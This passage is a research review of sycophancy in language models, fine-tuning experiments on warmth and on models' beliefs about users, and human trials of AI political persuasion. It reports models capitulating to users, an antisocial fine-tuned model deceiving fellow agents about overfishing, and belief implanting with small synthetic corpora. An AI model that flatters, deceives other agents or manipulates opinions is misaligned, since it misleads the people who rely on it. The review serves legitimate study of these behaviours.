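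The training method also matters. SFT on the preferred replies produced less than half of DPO's increase, because it doesn't push the model away from the rejected ones. About 75,000 preference pairs produced the full effect of DPO, so one pair can have a much larger effect than one SFT example. This weakens the argument from the volume of SFT data.

### Human text and assistant text

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams measured different things. Perez and colleagues measured whether models agree with an opinion in the prompt, and Yao and colleagues also found this agreement in every base model they tested. The strongest evidence that flattery begins later in training comes from tests in which the user objects to an answer.

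Even those tests give different results for OLMo 3 7B. DPO raised capitulation by 20 points in Blank and colleagues' test, where users object without naming another answer, but by only 3 in Yang and colleagues', where users insist on a specific wrong answer and sometimes cite an invented paper. Yang's form of pressure already worked on the SFT model 60% of the time, so DPO had less left to add. In Huang and Cai's test, where the model defends a moral verdict that the researchers chose for it, the finished Instruct model yielded less than its base. Which training stage looks responsible therefore depends heavily on how the user applies pressure.

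The name of a training stage is also a poor guide to the data used in it. OLMo 3's base model has already seen instruction data in mid-training, so a behavior found in that model didn't necessarily come from ordinary human writing. The models that Perez and colleagues tested in 2022 are better evidence because they learned from text written before chatbot conversations were common online. Their agreement with users' opinions probably came from human writing.

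The largest increases came from other kinds of text. Validation in advice jumped at SFT, where models wrote many of the replies. OLMo 3's capitulation jumped once with instruction data and again with preference pairs whose replies all came from models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the models that wrote much of the SFT data had themselves been through preference training. A company's users or raters may have rewarded flattery in one model, and the next model may have learned it from that model's replies. Qwen3-32B may have learned it the same way, as Blank and colleagues' experiment doesn't explain why it gives in so often.

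Models probably learn from human text to give weight to what others say, while text written in an assistant's voice has more influence on whether they flatter their users. If so, changing the share of social text in pretraining would have little effect on flattery. Experiments that change only the assistant's replies during fine-tuning can directly test the influence of assistant text.

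## Fine-tuning experiments on warmth and on beliefs about users

Training a model on warmer replies can make it less accurate, even if the replies contain the same facts. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and asked GPT-4o to make each reply warmer without changing its meaning. They left the users' messages unchanged. They then used SFT to train five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the edited conversations.

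The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The gap grew when users were sad or mentioned a false belief:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
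| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These averages come from separate regressions, so small differences between rows mean little. The paper's headline figure, a rise of 10 to 30 points, must describe particular models and conditions, because the averages are near the bottom of that range or below it. The warm models were also about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

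### Is warmth to blame, or fine-tuning?

Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with "cold" replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The warm models did about as well as the originals on mathematics and general knowledge, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

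Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the fine-tuning caused the declines. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same collection and added a control that kept the original replies. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA. In the last column, the tone of each reply depended on its subject.

| Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone suited to subject |
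|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 65% | 65% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% | 73% | 76% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 70% | 71% | 71% |

Fine-tuning on the original replies did at least as much harm as fine-tuning on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from the mismatch between casual chat data and the tests.

That explanation doesn't account for the cold models, which were trained on the same conversations as the warm ones and were mostly unharmed. Shi and colleagues also used nearly ten times as much data, and their training did more general damage. Training on the original replies lowered Llama's score on a mathematics test from 39% to 25%, whereas Ibrahim's warm models did about as well as before on the same test. Damage that large could hide a smaller effect of tone. Their test of deference also couldn't have shown much of an increase, because the three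 models already sided with the user about 94% to 96% of the time.

Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that tone does matter. They collected 4,803 prompts closer to the tests and had GPT-4o write two sets of answers. One set was always warm, and the other was direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm on prompts that invite sycophancy and warm for emotional support. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the always-warm versions of the three models scored 27%, 22% and 55%, against 42%, 51% and 62% for the versions with varied tone. The test has only 125 questions, and firm answers probably differ from warm ones in substance as well as tone, because they concede less. Still, warmth in every reply probably reduces accuracy somewhat, and fine-tuning itself can reduce it further.

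Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to preserve every fact when it rewrote the replies, so their data shouldn't have contained many examples of agreeing with mistakes, although they checked only 50 of the 3,667 rewrites. The models had probably learned to associate warmth with agreement before this fine-tuning. They could have learned it from human conversation, in which people soften hard truths to protect a relationship, or from raters who rewarded warmth over correctness. The experiment can't distinguish between these sources.

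### What models assume users want

A reassuring reply may also result from a wrong guess about what the user wants. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with ELEPHANT, asked models to describe the person who wrote a message. For requests for personal advice and accounts of quarrels, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12% to 16% of the answers on average. For ordinary WildChat messages, the most common phrases mostly concerned creative writing.

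A model's description of a user might have nothing to do with how it replies. To test for a connection, the team had models rate each message on nine assumptions, such as that the user wants emotional support or is in the right. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the activations of two Llama models, then changed the activations while the models wrote their replies:

h′ = h + αv

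h is the model's activations, v is the probe's direction for one assumption, and α sets how strongly to push the activations along v. A negative α weakens the assumption. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted emotional support made replies more validating, and weakening it made them less so. Moderate pushes barely changed the replies' overall quality, which another model scored. Pushing along a direction trained to detect flattery itself also worked, but lowered quality much more.

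This is good evidence that user modeling affects flattery in advice, but steering only slightly changed how often models accepted a doubtful premise, and its effects on factual questions were weak and noisy. Models that assumed the user wanted objectivity hedged more, the opposite of the expected effect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a direction might capture emotional language that accompanies an assumption rather than the assumption itself.

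They think models make these assumptions because they learned from conversations between people. One group of participants judged what someone indirectly asking for reassurance wanted from another person, and 94% chose comfort or encouragement over information. Another group imagined putting the same questions to an AI, and 58% chose comfort or encouragement. For posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the figures were 68% and 54%. But the first group was asked what "the asker" was seeking, while the second was asked what they themselves would expect, and people may see themselves as less needy than strangers. A second survey with more closely matched wording also found that people expected more information and practical help from AI. This supports the finding that expectations differ, but the team didn't vary the amount of human conversation in any model's training data, so the proposed cause remains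 untested.

### Changing what a model believes about its users

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) used training to change a model's **social prior**, which is its general expectation about users' intentions before it interacts with a particular user. They used **synthetic-document fine-tuning**, which means training a model on generated articles, reports and posts that all presuppose a claim, so that the model comes to treat the claim as true. The model learns to predict the next token of these documents, as it does in pretraining, without seeing examples of how to treat a user.

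The team started with 1,625 scenarios based on public reports about how people use AI. Each scenario combined a field, a role and a task, such as a brand strategist who uses an assistant to study competitors. For each planned document, another model wrote four versions with the same task and genre but different motives:

| Corpus | What AI users mostly want | The brand strategist's aim |
|---|---|---|
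| Prosocial | To help others | Help a struggling artisans' cooperative find customers |
| Self-advancing | To pursue their own goals fairly | Earn a promotion |
| Task-focused | To get the task done | Finish the analysis and close the project |
| Antisocial | To exploit others | Manipulate a competitor's clients into breaking contracts |

Each corpus had 12,358 training documents totaling about 11 million words. Kumar and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on each corpus for about three passes, and repeated the training with three random seeds. The antisocial models endorsed, 98% of the time, the claim that AI users mostly exploit others, compared with 7% for the original model.

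To find out whether these beliefs affected behavior, the team used a trust game. The model starts with $10 and can send any whole number of dollars to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player decides how much to return. A model that sends *s* dollars and gets *r* back ends up with 10 − *s* + *r*, so sending money pays only if the other player returns more than a third of what they receive. In some versions, the model first saw a record of ten earlier exchanges, and in others a random device decided how much to return. The table shows the average number of dollars sent:

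| Who decides the return | Record | Original | Prosocial | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | 6.2 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| A user of AI assistants | Generous | 6.0 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| A random device | Generous | 5.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| A person | Exploitative | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| A random device | Exploitative | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

The antisocial models sent $0.08 to a person with an exploitative record, and $7.19 when a random device with the same record made the decision. A careful player would keep the $10 both times, because the record shows that little money comes back in either case. The models instead seem to distrust people, and AI users most of all.

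Some results are harder to interpret. When there was no record, the antisocial models sent less than the prosocial ones but more than the original model, despite scoring much lower on a trust questionnaire. They sent an unfamiliar person $3.47, while the original sent $1.54. Fine-tuning itself may have made the models send more, so comparing the trained versions with each other is more informative than comparing them with the original. The prosocial models also sent nothing after three exploitative exchanges but $4.3 after ten, which makes little sense as a response to evidence.

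### Suspicion and flattery

The models' beliefs also affected how they interpreted ordinary requests. Kumar and colleagues gave the models 300 tasks, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious wording, and asked them to judge the user's intent. The antisocial models attributed bad intent to 78% of the benign requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. For ambiguous requests, the figures were 99% and at most 23%.

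When the team added five earlier requests from the same user, the antisocial models inferred bad intent in ambiguous requests equally often whether those earlier requests were exploitative or prosocial. The other trained models inferred it 26 to 29 percentage points more often when the earlier requests were exploitative. A strong prior can have nearly the same effect even on a model that reasons correctly. Suppose a user's history is five times as likely to come from a well-meaning person as from an exploitative one. A model that starts with a 5% probability of bad intent would lower it to about 1%, but one that starts at 95% would still be at 79%.

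Believing the worst of users did not make the models more sycophantic. Judges scored replies to 300 requests for advice from 1 to 5 on three of ELEPHANT's measures, and the antisocial models scored lowest on all three. When asked to describe the users, the antisocial models mentioned manipulation, deception or similar motives in 36% of cases, compared with 8% or less for the other models. One post came from someone who didn't feel like helping their husband negotiate a car repair. The original model described the person as feeling unappreciated, while an antisocial model described them as using the task as "emotional leverage".

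This fits the idea that models flatter less when they don't assume that users need comfort, but the antisocial training changed more than beliefs about users. On personality questions, the share of Machiavellian answers rose from 22% to 96%. The models also gave more help with malicious requests, scoring 0.27 on a scale where 1 means full help, compared with 0.03 for the original. A model that only distrusted its users would have given less help, so the drop in flattery may come from a colder character rather than from suspicion of users.

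The same change appeared in a simulation where five models shared a lake and had to avoid overfishing it for 12 months. Groups of five original models always succeeded. All 15 groups with one antisocial member failed, while 14 of the 15 groups with one prosocial member lasted the full year. In one run, the antisocial member planned to exceed the agreed catch by an amount small enough to pass off as a mistake, then told the others it hadn't meant to.

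Kumar and colleagues also tested other explanations. A corpus that left out descriptions of how assistants behave produced much the same beliefs and low trust, while training on text about misaligned AI did not. Training on stories of misfortune that was nobody's fault didn't make models suspicious of users either, so a bleak tone alone wasn't enough to cause the suspicion.

### A second model and smaller doses

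The team repeated the work on OLMo 3.1 32B, with mixed results. The trained models again endorsed their own corpus's account of users, doing so in all 240 answers. The antisocial models again scored lowest on validating users and on accepting doubtful premises. In the trust game, prosocial models sent more than antisocial ones to an unfamiliar person ($3.4 against $1.1) but predicted slightly less in return ($12.6 against $13.2), so the predicted returns can't explain why they sent more.

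After an exploitative record, the antisocial OLMo models sent $3.5 when a device decided the return and $1.5 when a person did. This gap is much smaller than Qwen's, and the prosocial models sent more than the antisocial ones in the device version ($6.5). In the fishing simulation, all 15 groups of prosocial models collapsed, and the original model's groups lasted the year in only three of five runs. The OLMo appendix doesn't report the test of users' intent, so the 78% figure comes only from Qwen.

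About 130 antisocial documents, each seen about three times, were enough to change Qwen's beliefs. When these documents made up 1% of the training tokens and web text the rest, the model endorsed the antisocial claim 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. Larger shares strengthened the belief but didn't change behavior as steadily. Models sent an unfamiliar person $4.38 on average with a 1% share and $3.51 when all the documents were antisocial.

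### Teaching a model to ignore the user's opinion

Developers can also use a small amount of data to reduce flattery. An early study, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), turned labeled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. An invented user, such as a professor of linguistics, then agreed or disagreed with each claim. The right answer depended only on the claim, so the user's opinion did not help the model answer.

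Wei and colleagues trained four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM on this data for 1,000 steps, mixed with a smaller amount of ordinary instruction data. Afterwards, the models sided with the user on the Perez opinion questions 4.7% to 10% less often. Before the training, the models also tended to agree with users who endorsed absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956,446. After it, the three larger models rejected these sums almost every time. The training data contained no arithmetic and no questions of opinion, so the models had learned something fairly general.

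The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, did the opposite and agreed with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suggest that it couldn't distinguish true training claims from false ones. Correct answers are effectively random to such a model, so it learns to guess once a user gives an opinion. For this reason, the team had removed from each model's training data the claims it got wrong when no user was mentioned. Without this filter, a 62-billion-parameter model also behaved erratically. The filter may have failed for the smallest model because many of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

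Small models can benefit from the method, at least on questions like those in their training data. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied it to a SmolLM model and reduced its sycophancy rate from 24% to 1%, but the test had only 100 questions, all from the dataset that supplied the training examples. The mixed-tone data from Shi and colleagues, which included firm replies to prompts that invite sycophancy, had a much smaller effect on Llama. After training, Llama resisted the user's opinion 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%. Neither result shows whether such training reduces flattery in advice, where there is often no correct answer to train on.

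### Flattery from neutral data

Removing flattering examples won't help if there are none to remove. As the previous section described, Blank and colleagues found that DPO made OLMo 3 capitulate more because the model that wrote the preferred replies capitulated far more than the one that wrote the rejected replies. The mathematics of DPO suggests why. Training implicitly gives each reply *y* a reward:

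r(y) = β ln(π_new(y) / π_old(y))

Here π_new(y) and π_old(y) are the probabilities of the reply y under the model being trained and its starting version, and β is a constant. Suppose model C writes all the preferred replies and model R writes all the rejected ones. The reward that best explains the labels is then ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)), where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that C and R write the reply. Training therefore favors replies that C is more likely to write than R is, even on subjects absent from the data.

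For capitulation, Blank and colleagues approximate this by ln(s_C / s_R), where s_C and s_R are the two models' capitulation rates. If C capitulates 45% of the time and R 2%, the value is about 3.1. If R instead capitulates 40% of the time, the value falls to about 0.1, although the preferred replies still come from the same model. Six other training methods that contrast good replies with bad ones raised capitulation at least as much as DPO did.

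The team tried to filter out the harmful pairs. They measured how the model's activations differed between the two replies in each pair, then ranked the pairs by how closely that difference matched the change DPO had caused on the test questions. Removing the top 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs didn't reduce capitulation, although in earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs with this method had cut a different unwanted behavior by 63%. The team also used another method to pick out the 25,000 pairs that should have encouraged sycophancy most. Training on those pairs raised capitulation by less than three points more than training on random pairs.

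Selection works better on some other datasets. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the same method to pick 25,000 of 740,000 pairs from an older preference collection, Tülu 2.5. The chosen pairs made models more sycophantic than a random subset did. Blank and colleagues found the same for Tülu 2.5 and think selection works better there because its replies didn't all come from a single pair of models. Choosing models with similar capitulation rates to write both kinds of reply, or drawing replies from a large pool of models, is therefore a more reliable precaution than filtering.

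### Content, share and timing

In most of these experiments, the amount of each kind of text hardly changed, but behavior changed a lot. Kumar's prosocial and antisocial corpora contain almost equal amounts of text about people, yet they leave models with opposite beliefs about users. Measuring the share of social text in a training mix would not reveal this difference. The warm and cold conversations differed only in the assistant's style, and Blank's preference pairs didn't differ in any way a reader would notice.

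In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had models rewrite users' messages in the voices of invented people, varying typing habits, slang and fluency while keeping the request the same. They then generated new replies with a model that could see a description of the person, but left the description out of the training data. Models trained on these conversations matched their style to users more closely without being told to. The conversations included replies adapted to clues in a user's writing, which may be rare in raw social text.

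These results may not carry over to pretraining. The 130 documents that changed Qwen's beliefs contain about 140,000 tokens, or roughly one 40-millionth of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Kumar and colleagues added them in a short final stage of training, when the model had already learned language and what an AI user is. If the same documents were spread through trillions of tokens, they would have far less influence on each training step, and later text could overwrite what the model learned from them.

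The documents were also far more consistent with each other than real text is. An ordinary corpus contains reports of fraud alongside accounts of people using AI to study or write to their landlords. Kumar and colleagues asked five leading models what users mostly want, and all five ranked legitimate self-advancement first. So current training data doesn't seem to have led these models to expect antisocial users, although their developers' later training may have corrected such an expectation.

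Fine-tuning could also understate the effects of pretraining. Kumar's method trained only a small set of added weights, whereas pretraining shapes every weight and forms the associations that fine-tuning later draws on, such as the one between warmth and agreement. Before the fishing simulation, the team trained every Qwen model for 100 steps on an unrelated skill, calling software tools, and the antisocial models still behaved exploitatively. But 100 steps is very little training compared with the millions of examples in a normal SFT stage. A better test would mix the four corpora into pretraining, put each model through the usual SFT and preference training, and then measure how it judges a benign request.

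## Trials of persuasion with human participants

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of randomized persuasion trials. The researchers recruited 76,977 UK adults and had most of them talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to persuade them of a stance the researchers had chosen. Participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

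The average effect was 9.4 points. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved people 41% and 52% more, respectively, than a 200-word message by the same model did. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

### What made a model more persuasive

The table shows how much each change added to the effect and how the share of the models' factual claims that were accurate changed. GPT-4o extracted and checked these claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

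| Change | Added persuasion, in points | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much pretraining compute | +1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) | More, when later training was identical |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | 10 to 16 points fewer in the most persuasive models |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | +2.32 (p < 0.001) | 2.2 points fewer |
| Reward model choosing replies, developers' models | +0.63 (p = 0.003) | – |
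| SFT on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (p = 0.23) | 4.9 points more |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) | – |

Compute depends on both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, so the first row doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training data. The relationship between compute and persuasiveness was clearest among open models that the team had trained for chat in the same way. It was too uncertain to establish among models post-trained by their developers. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, probably because OpenAI had changed its post-training. This difference is larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute.

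For SFT, the team trained Llama 3.1 models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. For the reward model, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a conversation would be, given what had been said so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness. This raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the August 2024 GPT-4o.

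Imitation may have failed because people change their ratings for many reasons besides the model's arguments. Selecting conversations with large shifts partly selects people whose ratings change easily, and a model can't learn much from copying the replies those people received. The reward model also learned from noisy outcomes, but its training data let it compare persuasive conversations with unpersuasive ones.

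Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was prompted to use facts, compared with 78% under other prompts. But false claims don't seem to be what makes the models persuasive. When told to invent information, the largest Llama model made slightly more false claims and was, if anything, less persuasive.

### Facts or tailoring

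Asking the model for facts added about five times as much persuasion as giving it personal information about the participant. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three kinds of personalization. The simplest put the participant's initial rating and reasons into the prompt. The other two trained either the persuading model or the reward model on conversations accompanied by this information and details such as age, education and party. None of the three increased persuasion by more than one point.

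Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Differences in claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. This fits the earlier suggestion that reference works and academic papers may matter more for persuasion than conversation does. In the experiments by Aryabumi and colleagues, factual knowledge fell as the share of code rose, so code could make a model less persuasive, as the hypothesis predicts, but for a different reason.

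Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later tested this explanation more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They pitted models against people, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. They also wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Against debaters who had since received extra coaching, the models led by 4.1 points, but this lead fell to zero when the team limited the models to the debaters' length and speed.

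Slowing the model down and shortening its replies cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by 11.8 points, and their ratings of how well the other party understood them fell by 6.8. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasion. The limits on speed and length change more than the number of claims, though, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of making fewer claims.

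"Knowledge" may also be the wrong word for what the models were using. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims did (75%). How much participants thought the other party had made up was almost unrelated to how much it had actually made up (r = 0.05). A model may therefore need only a large supply of relevant, plausible claims, and learning many true facts is one way to get it.

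The personalization test measured only the effect of giving a model extra information about its participant. Every model could already read what the participant wrote, and an earlier section described how much models can infer from ordinary text. The small effects of personalization therefore don't show that user modeling is useless. A prompt to draw out the person's views before arguing is closer to a test of user modeling, and it did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. A prompt to appeal to the person's moral values also did worse.

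### The case for personal information

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents had the participant's demographic details. The odds of a participant agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with those details than when it was a person without them. The paper also reports this result as 64.4%, since 1.812 ÷ 2.812 ≈ 0.644.

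This comparison changes both the opponent and the information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the details isolates the effect of the information. The paper originally reported that difference as significant (p = 0.04), but the journal published a correction in September 2026. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the details raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (p = 0.07).

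The trial is therefore compatible with either a large benefit from personal information or none. Its estimates imply that GPT-4 without the details raised the odds by about 22% over a human (1.812 ÷ 1.487 ≈ 1.22). An earlier preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reported a 21.3% increase for the same comparison, which was also not significant. Hackenburg's trials had far more participants and give a much narrower range, so they are stronger evidence of the average effect.

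*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reviews the conflicting results on personalization and suggests that personality traits or moral values would be more useful than demographic details. Mistakes can also make personalization backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more donations than generic ones in only one of two studies, while appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Many of the inferences chat models make about their users are wrong, so a model that tailored its arguments to all of these inferences might be less persuasive than one that didn't personalize.

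*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested user modeling directly. A persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts about the proposals and withholding others. In the first experiment, the target was a program that responded only to facts relevant to its assigned preferences. Persuaders either saw the target's information and preferences or had to ask about them. In the third experiment, the targets were people with their own views.

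| Persuader succeeds | OpenAI's o3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Program, views hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program, views shown | 65% | 22% |
| Real people, views hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Real people, views shown | 94% | 54% |

Revealing facts at random would succeed with the program at most 10% of the time, so o3 showed no sign that it could find out the program's preferences and use them. Yet it persuaded real people about as often as human persuaders did. When the targets' views were hidden, o3 gave them an average of 5.1 pieces of information per game and asked 0.6 questions about what they knew or wanted, compared with 2.6 and 1.3 for human persuaders.

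A model can therefore persuade people without much user modeling, but the last row suggests that it could do better with a good description of the person. That row covers only 18 games for o3, and the benefit of seeing people's views was no longer significant when the team relaxed its rules for excluding games. Still, tailoring may be able to add more than the small average effect Hackenburg found.

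### Actions and everyday use

The link between factual claims and persuasion holds for opinions but not for actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 people to sign real petitions. Conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the effect on opinions was unrelated to the effect on signing (r = 0.05). Prompting models to give facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points.

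A prompt that let the model choose among all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points. Choosing well might involve user modeling, but this prompt beat the best single strategy, getting people to plan how they would act, by only 2.5 points. The models also changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition. They got signatures mostly from people who did, and reminding a supporter to sign may not take much knowledge or insight.

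In these trials, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general assistant and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks before the experiment began. Participants who already used AI could import a summary of their preferences from their old assistant. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36.

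Only 60% of the first group saw the subject mentioned. If the rest were unaffected, the effect on those who did was 0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. People in this group had only two or three conversations that mentioned the subject, on average, and the assistant's weeks of familiarity with them didn't make up for having so few chances to argue.

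Even effects from open conversations mostly fade. In the contest with debaters, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up with the same participants five to ten months later.

### Reading people and choosing the better argument

Users of Reddit's ChangeMyView forum award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) used 200 threads from the forum to test social inference and judgments of persuasion together. A model read a user's original post and one reply, then had to predict the belief, emotion and intent that the user would express next, choosing from four options for each. It also had to identify which of two replies had earned a delta. The table shows five of the 15 sets of results.

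| Model | Finding the winning reply | Belief | Emotion | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | 60.5% | 50.0% | 20.5% | 54.5% |
| Gemma 27B | 71.0% | 60.0% | 25.8% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 397B, without reasoning | 76.0% | 80.5% | 41.0% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.0% | 80.0% | 39.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 83.0% | 59.0% | 80.5% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Across all 15 results, the correlation between finding the winning reply and the average of the three inference scores is 0.60. But most of this correlation comes from small models that do badly at everything. Without the three smallest models, which account for four of the results, the correlation is 0.04. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the large Qwen model predict people's reactions about equally well but differ by 14 points in finding the winning reply.

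With 200 threads, each score for finding the winning reply has a standard error of about three points, so noise could hide a moderate relationship among the larger models. The winning replies were also 56% longer on average, so a model could find many of them by length, without modeling the user. When Zamani and colleagues removed the pairs with the most extreme differences in length, however, the ranking of models barely changed. More fundamentally, PERSO tests whether a model can recognize a persuasive reply, and a model that does this well might still write unpersuasive ones.

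### Trials that vary the training data

No published trial appears to have varied a model's pretraining data and then measured how the change affected people's opinions. Pooled results from existing trials don't establish whether there is an effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant differences in persuasiveness between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude models, but had only three to five results for each.

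The most relevant experiment varies fine-tuning data. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, mainly so that it would stop refusing to write persuasive text. They then used supervised fine-tuning on claims paired with persuasive arguments, followed by preference training on pairs of arguments that differed in how much they had persuaded people. The 835 participants read either neutral text or a model's arguments on ten issues, personalized with their own details.

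SFT on arguments made the model 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than the conspiracy-trained version, and preference training added almost nothing. The SFT result seems to conflict with Hackenburg's, but Hackenburg's Llama models could already hold a persuasive conversation, whereas a model just trained on conspiracy websites may have had to learn how to argue for a given claim. The trial also had no version given the same amount of extra training on ordinary text for comparison.

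In this trial, personalized arguments from GPT-4 had no more effect than neutral text, although GPT-4 models have persuaded people in much larger trials. This discrepancy is a reason for caution about the whole trial.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) also trained models on debate data and made them more persuasive, but the listeners were other language models. Using models as listeners makes it practical to compare many training mixtures, though they may not respond to arguments as people do.

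### A trial of pretraining mixtures

Hackenburg's first experiment comes close to a comparison of pretraining data. Different developers pretrained Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 32B on different data but with nearly equal compute, and Hackenburg's team gave both models the same chat training. However, the Qwen model has four times as many parameters, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

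A proper trial would need at least four mixtures:

- a reference mixture
- more social text in place of code
- more social text in place of academic papers
- more code in place of academic papers, with social text unchanged

All the models would have the same size, number of training tokens, SFT and preference training. Each participant would talk to one of them about a randomly chosen issue, and a control group would chat about something unrelated.

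The number of participants depends on how much people's final ratings vary for reasons other than the model. Hackenburg's estimate for personalization has a standard error of about 0.107 points. If about half of the roughly 91,000 persuasive conversations used personal information, that implies a standard deviation σ of:

σ ≈ 0.107 × √91,000 ÷ 2 ≈ 16 points

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points between two models at the usual 5% level, a trial needs this many people per model:

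n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Detecting a one-point difference would take about 4,000 people per model, and detecting half a point would take 16,000. One point is a reasonable target because it is somewhat less than the predicted gain from ten times as much compute.

Comparing one model from each mixture isn't enough, however, because two models trained on the same mixture with different random seeds may also differ. Nobody has measured how much they differ in persuasiveness. Suppose the standard deviation between such models is half a point. With one model per mixture, the standard error of the comparison would be at least 0.71 points however many people took part, so a real one-point difference could easily look like chance. With *k* models per mixture and *n* people spread across them, it is:

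standard error = √(2 × 0.5² ÷ k + 2 × 16² ÷ n)

With eight models per mixture and 1,000 people per model, the estimated difference between two mixtures would have a standard error of about 0.36 points, and the trial would have slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. Four mixtures would take 32 training runs and 32,000 people, plus a few thousand for the control group. That is less than half the number of participants in Hackenburg's trials. Training 32 models large enough to argue well would probably cost more than running the trial with participants.

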